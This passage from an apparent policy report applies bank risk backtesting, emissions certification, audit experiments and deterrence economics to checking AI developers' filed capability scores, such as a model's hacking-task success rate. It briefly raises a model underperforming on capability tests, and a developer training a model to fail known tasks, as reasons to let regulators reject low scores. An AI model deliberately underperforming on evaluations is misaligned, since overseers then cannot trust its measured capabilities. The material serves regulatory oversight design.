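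The middle zone exists because luck affects the number of exceptions, so no single threshold reliably separates accurate models from poor ones. The Basel Committee's *Guidance on use of the internal models approach* calculates that an accurate model has a 10.8% chance of producing five or more exceptions in a year. A poor model that covers only 97% of days has a 12.8% chance of producing four or fewer. Raising the threshold to seven would wrongly flag few accurate models, but the poor model would pass 37.5% of the time.

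Under the original guidance, the multiplier should rise in the middle zone unless the bank shows that its model is sound. In the red zone, the supervisor raises the multiplier automatically or, under the current rules, may stop the bank from using the model.

The current rules also close two loopholes. If a day's profit or estimate is missing, that day counts as an exception. The bank must also compare its estimate with both its actual result and the result it would have had if it had kept the previous day's positions. The larger number of exceptions counts, so the bank can't use lucky trades later in the day to hide a bad estimate. These checks haven't removed the incentive to understate risk, and there is evidence that some banks still do.

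### A test for the filed 8 in 100

Suppose a law made the filed score of 8 hacking tasks in 100 a limit. The agency would prepare 100 new tasks of similar difficulty and run the filed version of the model under the filed conditions. If the model's true success rate is $p$ and the tasks are independent, its chance of completing at least $k$ tasks is

$$P(X \ge k) = \sum_{x=k}^{100} \binom{100}{x} p^x (1-p)^{100-x}.$$

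A model with a true rate of 8% will often complete 9 or 10 tasks by luck, so the agency shouldn't react to every result above 8. The Basel Committee starts its amber zone at the first count where an accurate model has at least a 95% chance of producing that count or a lower one, and its red zone where that chance reaches 99.99%. With $p = 0.08$, amber starts at 13 completed tasks and red at 20.

A model with a true completion rate of 8% would complete 13 or more tasks in 5.6% of tests, and 20 or more in about one test in 8,600. A model with a true rate of 30% would complete 20 or more in 99.1% of tests, so the agency would almost certainly catch the gap in the running example. A smaller understatement is harder to detect. A model with a true rate of 15%, nearly twice the declared rate, would complete 20 or more tasks in only 11% of tests, and 13 or more in 75%.

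The agency could improve its chances by using more tasks, as the next table shows. The threshold is the start of the amber zone.

| Tasks in the test | Threshold | False alarms if the true rate is 8% | Caught if 15% | Caught if 30% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 4 | 7% | 35% | 89% |
| 100 | 13 | 6% | 75% | More than 99.9% |
| 200 | 23 | 5% | 94% | More than 99.9% |

The response to an amber result should be mild, because a developer with an accurate figure would still have about a 21% chance of at least one amber result a year if the agency ran a new 100-task test every quarter. The agency could ask for the test logs and an explanation, and then run more tasks. If the developer had lost its logs, the agency could count the missing runs as successes, just as bank supervisors count missing days against a bank.

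After a red result, the agency could presume that the filed figure was wrong and immediately apply the safeguards that a higher figure would have required. The developer could argue its case afterwards. The agency could also stop testing as soon as the model had completed 20 tasks. A model with a 30% success rate would reach that point after attempting about 67 tasks on average.

The developer's own score is uncertain too. A model that completes 8 of 100 tasks could plausibly have a true rate as high as 14%, the upper end of a one-sided 95% confidence interval. A careful developer would declare 14% to leave itself a safety margin. The amber zone would then start at 20%, and a model with a true rate of 30% would still score in it 99.1% of the time.

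Developers should build any margin into the figure they file, as under EU labelling rules. A developer that measured 12 shouldn't be able to file 8 because the agency doesn't question results below 13.

A declared limit works only if declaring a higher number puts the firm at a disadvantage. When they declare higher figures, engine manufacturers lose credits, appliance suppliers get a worse label and banks have to hold more capital. If a higher hacking score brought no extra duties, an AI developer could declare 100 out of 100 and never exceed its limit. California's SB 53 does not itself require safeguards for a high score, so the only extra duties are those in the developer's own framework. A legislature that wanted declared limits would also have to decide which safeguards to require at each level.

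### Better methods, leaked tasks and new versions

Engines, refrigerators and trading losses are easier to measure than AI capabilities, partly because people will find better ways to draw out a model's abilities after the developer has filed. Engine regulators face a milder version of this problem, because mechanics can adjust an engine in ways that make it pollute more. For engines from model year 2027, the Code of Federal Regulations requires a manufacturer to meet its limits at every setting that people can practically reach. A physical setting on a mid-sized engine counts as reachable if a qualified mechanic can change it within 60 minutes using parts that cost no more than $60. A software setting generally counts if an experienced mechanic can change it with available tools.

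An AI rule could limit effort in the same way. The developer would file a narrow score, measured with fixed tools and 2.5 million tokens per task, and a broad score, the best result a skilled engineer could get in a week with public software and up to 50 million tokens per task. The agency could use the narrow score to check whether the developer had tested its model properly, and would learn more about the danger from the broad one. In the running example, the developer would have had to file both the 8 and the 30. The broad test is expensive, using up to 5 billion tokens for 100 tasks compared with 250 million for the narrow one, but the agency could make the developer pay for it, as the EPA does in its audits.

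The developer could also add a margin for expected progress, like the engine maker's allowance for wear. If it thought better public tools would raise its model's broad score from 30 to 36 within a year, it would declare at least 36. If the margin proved too small, it would have to file a new figure within, say, 30 days of learning about the higher result, and add the matching safeguards. Because a developer can add safeguards to a model on its own servers but can't recall one that people have already downloaded, it should declare a larger margin before releasing a model for download.

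Sudden advances also make the statistics less reliable. If 20 of the 100 tasks depend on the same trick, one new technique could solve all 20 at once, so the results would not be independent. The Basel Committee recognises a similar problem when one market upheaval causes many exceptions, and it allows supervisors to respond differently, but only in extraordinary circumstances. An AI agency could reduce the problem by choosing varied tasks and checking whether unexpected successes had a common cause.

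Leaked tasks can make a model look more or less capable than it is. A model that saw the answers in its training data may complete 30 tasks without being able to attack unfamiliar systems, and counting those tasks against the developer would be unfair. But a developer that knew the tasks could also train its model to fail them. Banks avoid this problem because every trading day produces a new result.

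An AI agency would have to write tasks after the model's training ended, keep them secret and retire them after use. This takes skilled people, and a small set of tasks is a weak test. OpenAI used 20 new flaws in its second test of Astra. With 20 tasks, the agency would catch a 15% model only about a third of the time.

The agency's new tasks may also be easier or harder than the developer's old ones. The agency could check by running an older public model on both sets. If that model completed 5 of the developer's tasks and 10 of the agency's, the agency's set would probably be easier, and the agency should adjust the threshold before blaming the developer.

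The EU's clause on products that recognise a test is also useful here, but it covers only products designed to do so. An AI model might underperform without its developer intending it. A filing rule should therefore let the agency reject a low score whenever there is good evidence that the model performed below its capability, whatever the reason.

A declared limit has to specify which version of the AI model it covers. The Code of Federal Regulations requires an engine manufacturer to amend its certification application before making any change that may affect emissions. If the engine family is already certified, the manufacturer can start producing the changed engines as soon as it submits the amendment. But by doing so it agrees to recall them at its own expense if the EPA later finds that they don't comply.

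This would suit AI developers, who often release updates faster than an agency could review them. A developer could file a short amendment and release the new version immediately, provided it withdrew that version if the agency found it over the limit. It could reuse old test results only if it showed that the changes didn't affect the relevant capability. It should also keep a frozen copy of each filed version and its tools, so that the agency could still test that version after the developer replaced it. Engine manufacturers must keep their test records for eight years.

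### Harms too rare to count

A bank supervisor gets about 250 results a year, and even an accurate model produces a few exceptions. Nobody could check a forecast of catastrophe this way. Suppose a developer files a 1-in-10,000 chance per year that its model will cause a catastrophe, and the true chance is 1 in 100. The probability of no catastrophe in ten years would be $0.99^{10}$, or about 90%, so the developer would probably look accurate for a decade despite understating the risk a hundredfold.

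The limit should therefore apply to events frequent enough to count, such as completed hacking tasks or safeguard failures. Bank supervisors make a similar compromise. The Basel Committee originally based capital requirements on possible losses over ten days but tested banks' models on one-day losses, because a bank's positions can change too much in ten days for a fair comparison.

A developer might declare that attackers get past its safeguards in at most 1% of attempts. If the agency made 250 varied attempts, it could use the bank thresholds unchanged, asking questions after 5 successes and presuming a breach after 10. If the true rate were 4%, the agency would see at least 5 successes about 97% of the time.

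Neither measure would show how likely a catastrophe is, because that also depends on who uses the model and how well their targets are protected. A low hacking score is not evidence of a low biological weapons risk, so the developer would have to declare a separate limit for each kind of danger.

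## Economic models of when firms report risk truthfully

A developer that understates what its model can do may avoid costly safeguards, but it risks a penalty if caught. Economists have analysed this trade-off for polluters, taxpayers and especially banks, which often know more about their own risks than their supervisors do. The economists' models leave out a lot, but they help show how large a penalty has to be to deter this, and what an agency can do if it can't impose one that large.

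### When a false figure pays

A developer that cares only about money will report truthfully if

$$p \times F > G,$$

where $p$ is the chance that the agency detects and proves the understatement, $F$ is the penalty and $G$ is what the developer gains by understating.

Suppose a developer's model completes 8 hacking tasks in a small test and 30 in a large one. If the developer reports the larger result, it must add safeguards that delay the release, at a cost of $20 million. If it reports only the smaller result, it avoids the delay. A penalty of $1 million, California's maximum for one violation, would not deter the developer even if the agency caught every such case, because hiding the larger result would still save it $19 million. If the agency catches one case in ten, the penalty must exceed $20 million ÷ 0.1 = $200 million to deter the developer.

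The result depends on how the law counts violations. A developer might repeat the 8 in a system card, several quarterly summaries and a few public statements. If these counted as ten separate violations, they would cost the developer at most $10 million, which is still only half of what it gained. But if each day that a false figure stayed online were a separate violation, the maximum would pass $200 million after 200 days. California's Unfair Competition Law allows a penalty of up to $2,500 per violation, so a court would have to count more than 80,000 misleading communications to pass $200 million.

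An order to stop offering the model can cost far more than a fine. The table assumes that the model earns $5 million a day and that one discovery exposes all the violations. The penalty must exceed the amount shown.

| Chance of detection | Fine | Violations at $1 million each | Halt to deployment |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | $20 million | 20 | 4 days |
| 50% | $40 million | 40 | 8 days |
| 10% | $200 million | 200 | 40 days |
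| 2% | $1 billion | 1,000 | 200 days |

If the penalty is a halt in sales, the agency doesn't need to know how much the model earns. If understating the risk saves the developer four days of sales and the agency catches one case in ten, the halt must last more than $4 \div 0.1 = 40$ days to deter it. This assumes that a day of sales is worth as much later as it was at release. But by the time the agency acts, the developer may have replaced the model with a newer one and would lose little from a halt. A halt would also hurt customers who rely on the model, and a developer that expects the agency to back down for their sake will take the threat less seriously.

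*Both Eyes Open* (Bova, Di Stefano and Han, 2023) models a related penalty in a race between AI companies. Companies that skip safety work move faster, but a regulator slows them down if it catches them. If the chance of detection is high enough, companies can switch from all being unsafe to all being safe. The regulators in this model are private firms that the government pays. Bova and colleagues warn against paying them only for the violations they catch, because companies would behave well under a skilled regulator, which would then earn nothing and stop investing in its skills. They recommend paying a regulator unless it misses unsafe behaviour it should have caught.

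### Lower penalties for owning up

*Optimal Law Enforcement with Self-Reporting of Behavior* (Kaplow and Shavell, 1994) models how much less a person should pay for reporting their own harmful act. In the basic model, the authority examines people at random and fines those it catches. A person who confesses pays a smaller, certain amount and avoids the examination. If that amount equals the chance of detection times the full fine, the same people will commit the act as before, but all of them will confess and the authority will have fewer people to examine.

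If an agency catches one understatement in ten and fines the developer $250 million when it does, the expected fine is $25 million. The agency could therefore charge $25 million, or slightly less, to a developer that corrects its own filing before anyone else notices. A much lower charge would make understatement profitable. If the charge were only $5 million, the developer could file an understated claim, save $20 million by releasing early, then confess and keep $15 million.

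Kaplow and Shavell also consider several acts that cause different amounts of harm. In the best scheme, the authority charges a truthful reporter nothing extra and a liar the maximum. It examines people who report no harm most often. For someone who reports act $i$, the chance of an examination should be

$$p_i = \frac{\bar r - r_i}{\bar s - r_i},$$

where $r_i$ is the charge for reporting that act, $\bar r$ is the highest such charge and $\bar s$ is the most that the authority can make anyone pay in total.

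An agency could apply this formula to risk tiers by treating the cost of safeguards as the charge. If the low tier costs a developer nothing, the middle tier $10 million and the top tier $20 million, and the agency can impose at most $200 million, it should test 10% of the models filed as low, $10 \div 190 = 5.3\%$ of those filed as middle, and none of those filed as top. A developer that filed a top-tier model as middle would pay $10 million and face a 5.3% chance of paying another $190 million. Its expected cost would be $20 million, the same as if it had filed truthfully, so a slightly higher testing rate would make truthful filing cheaper.

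To keep filings honest, an agency should spend most of its testing budget on models that developers call safe rather than on those with the most alarming ratings. It may have other reasons to examine dangerous models, such as checking their safeguards.

Imperfect tests raise the necessary penalty. If the agency tests one model in ten but its test misses a quarter of understatements, the effective detection rate is 7.5% and the fine must exceed $267 million. The offender must also be able to pay. A $267 million fine would deter a start-up with $50 million no more than a $50 million fine would. Kaplow and Shavell note that the threat of prison can make up for limited wealth and that, if the scheme works, the authority rarely has to imprison anyone.

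The model also assumes that people know what they have done. A developer that never ran the larger test has no result to confess.

### Naming your own limit

In *Capital Requirements for Market Risk* (1995), the US Federal Reserve Board sought comments on "pre-commitment", a system that would have relied much less on checking banks' risk models. A bank would state the largest trading loss it expected over the next few months, set aside that much capital, and pay a penalty if it lost more. Stating a lower figure would save on capital but make the penalty more likely, so a bank would choose the figure that balanced the two costs.

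The same idea could give an AI agency an honest estimate of a model's ability. Imagine that the agency tests every model on 100 new hacking tasks. Each extra task in the developer's declared limit costs it $1 million in safeguards, and each task that the model completes above the limit costs it $20 million in fines. If the limit is $C$ and the model completes $X$ tasks, the developer should raise the limit by one for as long as

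$$20 \times P(X > C) > 1,$$

or until the chance of exceeding the limit falls to 5%. A developer that believes its model has a true success rate of 8% would declare 13. One that believes the rate is 30% would declare 38. The agency can therefore infer what each developer believes without reading its test logs.

If the agency tested only one model in ten, the fine would have to be $200 million per task to have the same effect. A developer that declared 13% for a model that can solve 30% of the tasks could then owe about $3.4 billion, which many companies couldn't pay.

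Kupiec and O'Brien (1997), in *The Pre-Commitment Approach*, found this weakness in banks. Their model bank has government-insured deposits, so its owners keep the profits from a risky bet but can leave the worst losses to the insurer. Across 12 hypothetical banks, this insurance was worth 69 units in total. A fine of $1 for each dollar of loss above the declared limit cut its value to about 21, a $2 fine to about 11, and a $3 fine to about 10.

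A few of the banks took large risks at every penalty rate. They had few good loans to make, so their best strategy was to bet heavily on risky securities. If the bet failed, the bank became insolvent and couldn't pay the fine. Similarly, an AI developer that will run out of money without a successful launch has little reason to fear a fine that would arrive after its bankruptcy. The Federal Reserve Board asked whether it should limit the scheme to well-capitalised banks, and an AI agency might likewise let only financially sound developers set their own limits.

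The central bank also considered restricting trading instead of imposing fines. It expected this to be costly, since a bank unable to trade would struggle to cover its overheads and would probably lose its best traders. A ban on releasing new models could have a similar effect on an AI company, whose researchers might leave for a rival.

Another difficulty is that the people who choose the risk may not pay the penalty. Daripa and Varotto (1998), in *Value at Risk and Precommitment*, point out that shareholders pay a bank's fines, while its traders keep their past bonuses and can usually find other jobs. Controlling the traders more tightly would reduce profit, so shareholders tolerate some excessive risk. At an AI company, a manager who earns a bonus for an early release might also accept a risk that the owners would reject.

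Daripa and Varotto suggest putting a bank on probation after a breach. The bank would have to follow standard capital rules for a fixed period. This would limit its traders' freedom, which gives them a personal reason to be careful. Similarly, an AI developer that exceeded its declared limit could lose the right to rely on its own figures for a year and have to pass outside tests before each release.

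### Safeguards that ignore the filed figure

*Why 'Basel II' may need a leverage ratio restriction* (Blum, 2008) finds that when supervisors have a limited ability to catch or punish dishonest banks, they may need two kinds of capital requirement: one based on the risk each bank reports, and a minimum that applies to every bank, whatever risk it reports.

A simplified example shows why the minimum helps. A bank with $100 billion in assets must hold $8 billion of its owners' capital if it reports high risk and $2 billion if it reports low risk. Each dollar of capital costs the bank 10 cents a year more than a borrowed dollar, so a risky bank saves $600 million by lying. The supervisor catches one liar in ten but can't take more than the bank's capital, so the expected penalty is only $200 million and the bank lies. If every bank must hold at least $5 billion, the saving falls to $300 million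 and the expected penalty rises to $500 million, so the risky bank reports truthfully.

This example leaves out another effect of the minimum. Owners with more of their own money invested in the bank lose more if it fails, so they gain less from gambling with other people's money.

The required minimum is higher when the supervisor catches fewer liars. In the example, it must exceed $4 billion if the supervisor catches one liar in ten, and about $5.3 billion if it catches one in twenty. *Optimal Bank Capital Requirements* (Berardi and Marcelletti, 2017) describes the same relationship in Blum's model.

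An AI law could require basic safeguards for every frontier model, such as monitoring users for attempted hacking, whatever score the developer files. If these cost $15 million of the $20 million needed for full safeguards, a developer would gain only $5 million by understating its score. At a 10% detection rate, the fine would have to exceed $50 million instead of $200 million. The law could also require developers to deposit enough money in advance to cover the fine. But developers of harmless models would have to spend $15 million on safeguards they didn't need.

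Economists disagree about how well such minimums work for banks. Colliard (2015) concludes that they are counterproductive when banks can choose which risk model to show the regulator. One danger is that a minimum reduces lending by the banks it affects, which raises interest rates and makes it more profitable for other banks to understate their risk. Colliard prefers penalising banks that reported low risk and then suffered abnormally large losses, although he says this method needs changes for extreme, unlikely losses.

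*Leverage ratio requirement, credit allocation and bank stability* finds that a 3% minimum leverage ratio might make banks less stable if their risk models badly underestimate the risk of supposedly safe loans. Banks that used to make only low-risk loans would respond by making high-risk ones too. Similarly, an AI developer might have less reason to keep its model weak once it has paid for the basic safeguards.

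Berardi and Marcelletti argue that a single risk-based requirement can be enough if it comes with fines for misreporting, but they assume the regulator can catch false reports through periodic inspections. The case for basic safeguards is therefore strongest where an agency has few staff and can't impose large fines, as in the American states with AI laws.

### Licences that only safe developers want

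In *Incentive Aware AI Regulations*, Singh, Rodemann and colleagues (2026) design a system in which unsafe companies choose to stay out of the market. A company pays a fee to enter and picks a licence from a menu. The licence caps the price the company can charge, based on how its model performs in tests. The regulator designs the menu so that a company that breaks the rules can't expect to earn back its fee, while one that follows them can expect a profit.

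For example, a law might require a hacking success rate below 15%. The developer pays $20 million, and its model attempts 100 new tasks. If the model completes 10 or fewer, the developer is allowed to earn up to $200 million from it. Otherwise, the developer is not allowed to earn anything from it.

| True success rate | Chance of passing | Expected maximum revenue | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8% | 82% | $165 million | Enter |
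| 15% | 9.9% | $19.9 million | Stay out |
| 30% | Less than 0.001% | Less than $2,000 | Stay out |

A developer that knows its model is at 30% loses money by applying, whatever it writes in its filing, so the agency doesn't have to prove that anyone lied.

The main theorem is that a menu that attracts every compliant company and no others exists if and only if the rule's set of noncompliant test patterns is "closed and convex". A test pattern is the distribution of results that a model would produce over many tests. "Convex" means that any random mixture of two failing patterns also fails. "Closed" means that the set includes its boundary, so a model exactly at the limit fails.

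A limit on a single average score meets this condition, because mixing two models that exceed the limit gives a combined score that also exceeds it, but a checklist of separate limits often doesn't. For example, suppose a developer's models must score below 10% on both hacking and biological weapons tasks. One model scores 16% on hacking and 2% on biology, and another scores the reverse, so both fail. If the developer sends each request to one of the two at random, the combined service averages 9% on both tests and passes, although neither model has become safer.

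Singh and colleagues simulated this trick. A company that mixed three forbidden patterns obtained a profitable licence from a regulator that compared it with each pattern separately, but not from one that also ruled out every mixture. However, banning mixtures also forces some compliant companies to stay out. Another solution is to regulate a weighted average of the scores, but a developer could then offset a dangerous score in one area with a low score in another. An agency with the legal power to inspect the models behind the service could require each one to pass by itself.

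The theory makes the demanding assumptions that companies know how their own models will perform, act rationally and care about expected profit, and that the regulator controls what they can earn. A price limit would have little effect on a company that gives its model away to attract investors or sell other products. Singh and colleagues tested the licences on a system that classifies pictures of birds, so their test did not cover models that hide their abilities. The regulator still needs reliable test results, because a poorly run hacking test could lead it to grant a profitable licence for a dangerous model.

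### Paying for an honest probability

Some filings contain forecasts instead of test scores. A "proper scoring rule" is a formula that gives forecasters their best expected result when they report the probability they actually believe. A common version charges the developer

$$\text{payment} = K(q - x)^2,$$

where $q$ is the probability it filed, $x$ is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't, and $K$ is an amount that the agency chooses.

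Say that a developer believes there is a 30% chance that outside testers will get past its safeguards within a month, and that $K$ is $100 million. If it files 30%, its expected payment is

$$100 \times (0.3 \times 0.7^2 + 0.7 \times 0.3^2) = 21 \text{ million dollars}.$$

If it files 10%, the expected payment is

$$100 \times (0.3 \times 0.9^2 + 0.7 \times 0.1^2) = 25 \text{ million dollars}.$$

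Reporting honestly saves the developer $4 million. In general, a developer that believes the probability is $b$ but files $q$ pays an extra $K(q-b)^2$ on average. To deter understatement, this extra cost must exceed what the developer gains from it. If understating the probability by 0.2 let the developer avoid a $20 million delay, $K$ would have to exceed $500 million. The agency could give every developer a fixed refund so that honest ones didn't lose money, without changing the incentive.

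The rule does little to deter developers from understating the risk of rare disasters. If a developer believes there is a 1% chance of catastrophe this year and reports 0.01%, the two probabilities differ by only 0.0099. With $K$ at $100 million, the lie costs it less than $10,000 on average. To outweigh a gain of $20 million, $K$ would have to be about $204 billion.

A logarithmic rule penalizes very low forecasts more heavily. It charges the developer $K$ times the negative logarithm of the probability it gave to what actually happened. $K$ has to exceed about $552 million to outweigh the same $20 million. At that value, an honest developer pays about $5.5 million in a year without a catastrophe, while a dishonest one pays about $55,000. The dishonest developer pays more only if the catastrophe happens, when it owes $5.1 billion instead of the $2.5 billion it would have owed with an honest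 forecast.

If the company has only $1 billion, it loses everything after a catastrophe whichever forecast it filed, so it does better by lying and paying less in every ordinary year. The Federal Reserve Board raised the same concern about pre-commitment, noting that a bank might not care about a penalty it would face only if it were insolvent. It also warned that nobody could estimate the size of very unlikely trading losses with much precision. An honest forecast of an AI catastrophe would probably be even less precise, because no one has a record of past cases.

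### Firms that avoid finding out

The main objection to binding developers more tightly is that they may test less. Kolt and colleagues raise this concern about disclosure duties, and it follows directly from the deterrence arithmetic. Before running the 50-million-token test, a developer might think its model equally likely to complete 30 tasks or 8. If the developer can hide a bad result, the test requires only money and staff time. If a severe penalty forces it to report the 30 and accept a $20 million delay, the test also has an expected cost of $0.5 \times 20 = 10$ million dollars.

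A higher penalty for lying wouldn't apply to a developer that skips the test. It could even make the public less safe by encouraging developers to skip testing, because their engineers then wouldn't learn what the model can do and couldn't design safeguards for it.

Lawmakers can respond by making the test mandatory. Detecting a hidden result may require a whistleblower or an expensive investigation, but an official can see at once that a filing lacks a required test. Because detection is almost certain, the fine only has to exceed what the developer saves by not testing. If the test costs $2 million, the developer saves $12 million, far less than the $200 million fine needed to deter it from hiding a result.

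An agency can also assume the worst about missing data, as bank supervisors do when a day's trading result is missing. If it treats every untested model as a 30, a developer that skips the test is certain to bear the $20 million delay. A developer that runs the test expects to pay $12 million, including the cost of testing, so it has a reason to test. A developer that is already 95% sure of a bad result would expect to pay $21 million if it tested, so it would rather skip the test. The agency wouldn't learn the score, but the model would still get the safeguards that a 30 requires.

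This approach also discourages vague answers. If a form asks for the score, the token budget and the number of attempts, the agency can treat "limited cyber capability" as a missing answer. It shouldn't fill in an average score when an answer is missing, because developers with worse-than-average models would then prefer to be vague.

A developer could still run the required test badly, with weak prompts or poorly chosen tools, and the agency might not notice because the filing would look complete. Declared limits give the developer a financial reason to test carefully. In the pre-commitment example, a developer that thinks its model's success rate is equally likely to be 8% or 30% would declare a limit of 36% to protect itself. If it tested properly, it would declare either 13% or 38%, or 25.5% on average, which would save it about $10 million in safeguards. It has this incentive only if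 it expects someone else to test the model well later.

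## Experiments and field data on self-reported figures

Economic theory predicts that a firm will understate a risk when the gain exceeds the expected penalty. Researchers have tested this on polluting factories, taxpayers and banks, and found a good deal of understatement wherever the firm or taxpayer controlled the figure. Banks understated risk more when they gained more by doing so. Factory auditors became much more honest when someone other than the factory chose and paid them. Moving the signature on a form made no difference to honesty.

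### Auditors chosen by the factory

In the Indian state of Gujarat, factories likely to pollute heavily must hire an outside auditor, who measures their emissions three times a year and reports to the state pollution board. Audit teams needed recertification every two years, no firm could audit a plant for more than three years in a row, and an auditor could lose its licence for an inaccurate report. But the plant chose and paid the auditor. The average audit price was about 24,000 rupees ($480), although proper sampling at a typical textile plant cost around 40,000, so some auditors were evidently skipping samples.

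Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, worked with the board on a two-year experiment covering 473 plants, most of them textile factories. They left 240 plants under the old system and made four changes for the other 233, which they chose at random:

- The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random.
- A central fund paid the auditor a fixed 45,000 rupees per audit.
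- Staff from independent engineering colleges repeated a random 20% of the readings, without warning and usually within a couple of weeks.
- In the second year, accuracy affected pay. The least accurate quarter of auditors earned 35,000 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000 and the most accurate half 52,500.

Near the end, the colleges also repeated readings at a sample of plants under the old system, where auditors did not expect it. These auditors had reported that 93% of plants were within the legal limit for airborne particles from boilers, but the colleges found 59% above it. The auditors' readings also clustered suspiciously between 75% and 100% of the limit, as the table shows.

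| Plants | Auditors' readings just below the limit | Re-check readings just below the limit |
|---|---|---|
| Old system | 73% | 19% |
| New system | 39% | 14% |

Across all pollutants, auditors under the old system falsely reported about 29% of readings as compliant. The new system cut these false reports by about 80%. Better auditors can't explain the improvement. In the second year, 15 audit firms worked under both systems, and firms that did so reported higher pollution at the plants covered by the new rules.

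Duflo and colleagues tested the four changes as a package, so the experiment can't show how much each contributed. Reported pollution jumped at the start of the second year, when the accuracy bonus began, which suggests the bonus mattered. The researchers also argue that the changes depend on one another. If plants could still choose their auditors, an auditor would profit from a reputation for leniency even if someone occasionally repeated its readings. Without re-checks, auditors could take a higher fee without reporting more accurately.

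About six months after the last audits, plants under the new system were polluting 0.21 standard deviations less on average. Almost all of the reduction came from the dirtiest plants, and the share of readings within the limits hardly changed. The board's penalties probably explain this. The board threatened closure or cut off a plant's utilities in fewer than 10% of cases where its own inspectors found a reading up to 1.5 times the limit, but in more than 70% of cases where the reading was above ten times the limit. Plants seem to have cleaned up only if an honest report was likely to get them penalized. California's SB 53 does not itself require safeguards when a model gets a high hacking score, so more honest scores might not make developers more careful under that law.

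The experiment has other limits. About 30% of the plants filed no audit in the first year, although the share was similar in both groups. The experiment also lasted only two years, which may be too short for the colleges doing the re-checks to start colluding with auditors. Duflo and colleagues tentatively estimate that the reform cost $1,300 per plant and brought benefits worth $7,300, but most of the benefit figure depends on an uncertain estimate of the damage pollution does.

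The conflict of interest seen in Gujarat also arises in credit rating. Duflo and colleagues cite a comparison of two rating agencies, one paid by the companies it rated and the other by investors. Their ratings of the same company differed more when the company-paid agency probably had more business at stake. A similar conflict could arise in Illinois. Its AI law forbids developers from tying an auditor's pay to the result, but an auditor on a flat fee still has a reason to be lenient if the developer decides whether to hire it again next year.

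### Income that someone else reports

A tax authority doesn't have to rely on a worker's honesty about wages if the employer reports them too. Kleven, Knudsen and colleagues (2011), in *Unwilling or Unable to Cheat?*, measured how much difference this makes in a representative sample of more than 40,000 Danish taxpayers. The tax authority thoroughly audited a random half of them and did not audit the rest. The next year, it sent letters threatening an audit to randomly chosen people in both groups.

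The audits found almost no evasion on income that employers, banks or other third parties had reported, but substantial evasion on income that only the taxpayer reported. The rates in the working-paper version were 0.3% and 37%. The 37% figure is probably too low, since auditors can miss cash payments that leave no record. Overall evasion was modest because third parties reported about 95% of all income.

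Earlier audits and threatening letters led people to declare more of the income that only they reported, but had no effect on the rest. A higher tax rate, which makes cheating more profitable, increased evasion only slightly. For these taxpayers, the opportunity to cheat seems to have mattered more than the size of the gain.

Some claims in an AI filing could have a similar third-party record. A cloud company's bills record how much computing power a developer rented, so they could help show whether a model crossed the threshold of $10^{26}$ operations, or whether the developer paid for larger tests than those it filed. The bills are less useful if the developer owns its data centres or provides much of the cloud company's revenue. They also don't show how many hacking tasks the model completed. Unless an outside tester was present, only the developer reports that score, much as only a self-employed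 builder reports their cash income.

### Signing before filling in the form

Laws often require a company officer to sign a filing to confirm that it is accurate. A 2012 paper in the journal PNAS suggested that the position of the signature matters. In two laboratory experiments with 101 and 60 participants, people reported their earnings from a puzzle task on a mock tax form and received money according to what they claimed. They cheated less if they signed a declaration of honesty at the top of the form, before entering any numbers, than if they signed at the bottom. The paper also reported this effect among 13,488 customers of a car insurer who had to state their mileage. Other researchers cited the paper hundreds of times, and governments tried the idea on real forms.

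Later experiments did not confirm that people report more honestly when they sign a form at the beginning rather than at the end. Kristal, Whillans and colleagues (2020), in *Signing at the beginning versus at the end does not decrease dishonesty*, ran six experiments with 5,794 people in total, and all five researchers behind the original finding joined them for the last one. In one experiment, participants rolled a 12-sided die twice and reported the sum in exchange for lottery tickets. Honest reports would average 13. Those who signed first reported an average of 14.76 and the others 14.48, so both groups cheated a little and signing first did not reduce it. Four more experiments used word puzzles with no solution, so the researchers could identify individuals who falsely claimed to have solved them. The position of the signature made no difference in those experiments either.

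The sixth experiment repeated the first original experiment with 1,235 people. In the original, signing first lowered people's claimed performance by about one standard deviation, a very large effect. In the repeat, the difference was 0.04 standard deviations, which is indistinguishable from zero. A separate trial by a British local authority also found no significant difference between signing at the top and at the bottom.

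The insurance data also had an obvious problem. Before the experiment began, customers who would sign at the bottom had driven about 75,000 miles on average, and those in the other group about 60,000. Random assignment of so many people should have made the groups nearly equal. In August 2021 the research blog Data Colada showed that someone had fabricated the mileages in the file. PNAS retracted the paper on 13 September, according to a co-author's note on Many Co-Authors (2023), a website where researchers account for the data behind joint papers.

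Kristal and colleagues tested only the effect of where people sign, and say their results don't settle whether oaths and honour codes work in general. Several other laboratory studies have found that people cheat less after making an honesty pledge. But these studies involve individuals playing for small sums, often with no punishment for lying. An AI company's filing passes through lawyers and managers, and millions of dollars may depend on it.

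The better reason to require a senior officer's signature is legal, because it identifies a person who must either ask where the reported figure came from or explain later why they didn't. None of these experiments tested that effect. A legislature that wants signed filings should therefore attach a penalty to the signature, and needn't worry about where it goes on the page.

### Banks that run short of capital

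Experiments on large firms are rare, so most of the evidence on them comes from their filings. Banks provide the best records, because they have filed risk estimates for decades and those estimates can soon be checked against results. Houben (2018), in *The Strategic Underreporting of Bank Risk (Digest Summary)*, explains that regulators usually rely on banks' own figures because banking is too complex for regulators to do the analysis themselves. AI regulators are in much the same position.

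Banks estimate the daily loss they expect to exceed on only one day in 100. *The Strategic Underreporting of Bank Risk* (Begley, Purnanandam and Zheng, 2017) counted exceptions, the days on which banks lost more than this estimate. When a bank's own capital fell, it had substantially more exceptions in the next quarter. A low estimate reduces the capital a bank must hold, which helps the bank most when it has little capital. The pattern was stronger at banks with large trading operations.

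In a first draft from 2014, Begley and colleagues put a number on this. A fall of one standard deviation in a bank's capital led to three times as many excess losses. The published abstract gives no multiple, so the estimate may have changed. To see what a tripling would mean, suppose an accurate bank exceeds its estimate on 1% of days and a bank short of capital does so on 3%. If trading results follow a normal distribution, the second bank is reporting

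$$\frac{1.88}{2.33} \approx 0.81$$

of its true risk. An understatement of only 19% is therefore enough to triple the number of bad surprises.

Some of this underreporting may be unintentional, because a market crash can drain a bank's capital and also make its model, built on data from calmer years, too optimistic. Begley and colleagues therefore also looked at a point in the Basel rules where the expected benefit of understating risk changes abruptly. The results supported their view that banks understate risk to save capital. Underreporting was most frequent when the whole financial system was under stress, so the figures were least informative when accuracy mattered most, as the World Economic Forum's *Is bank risk under-reported?* (2015) points out.

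### Several banks, one borrower

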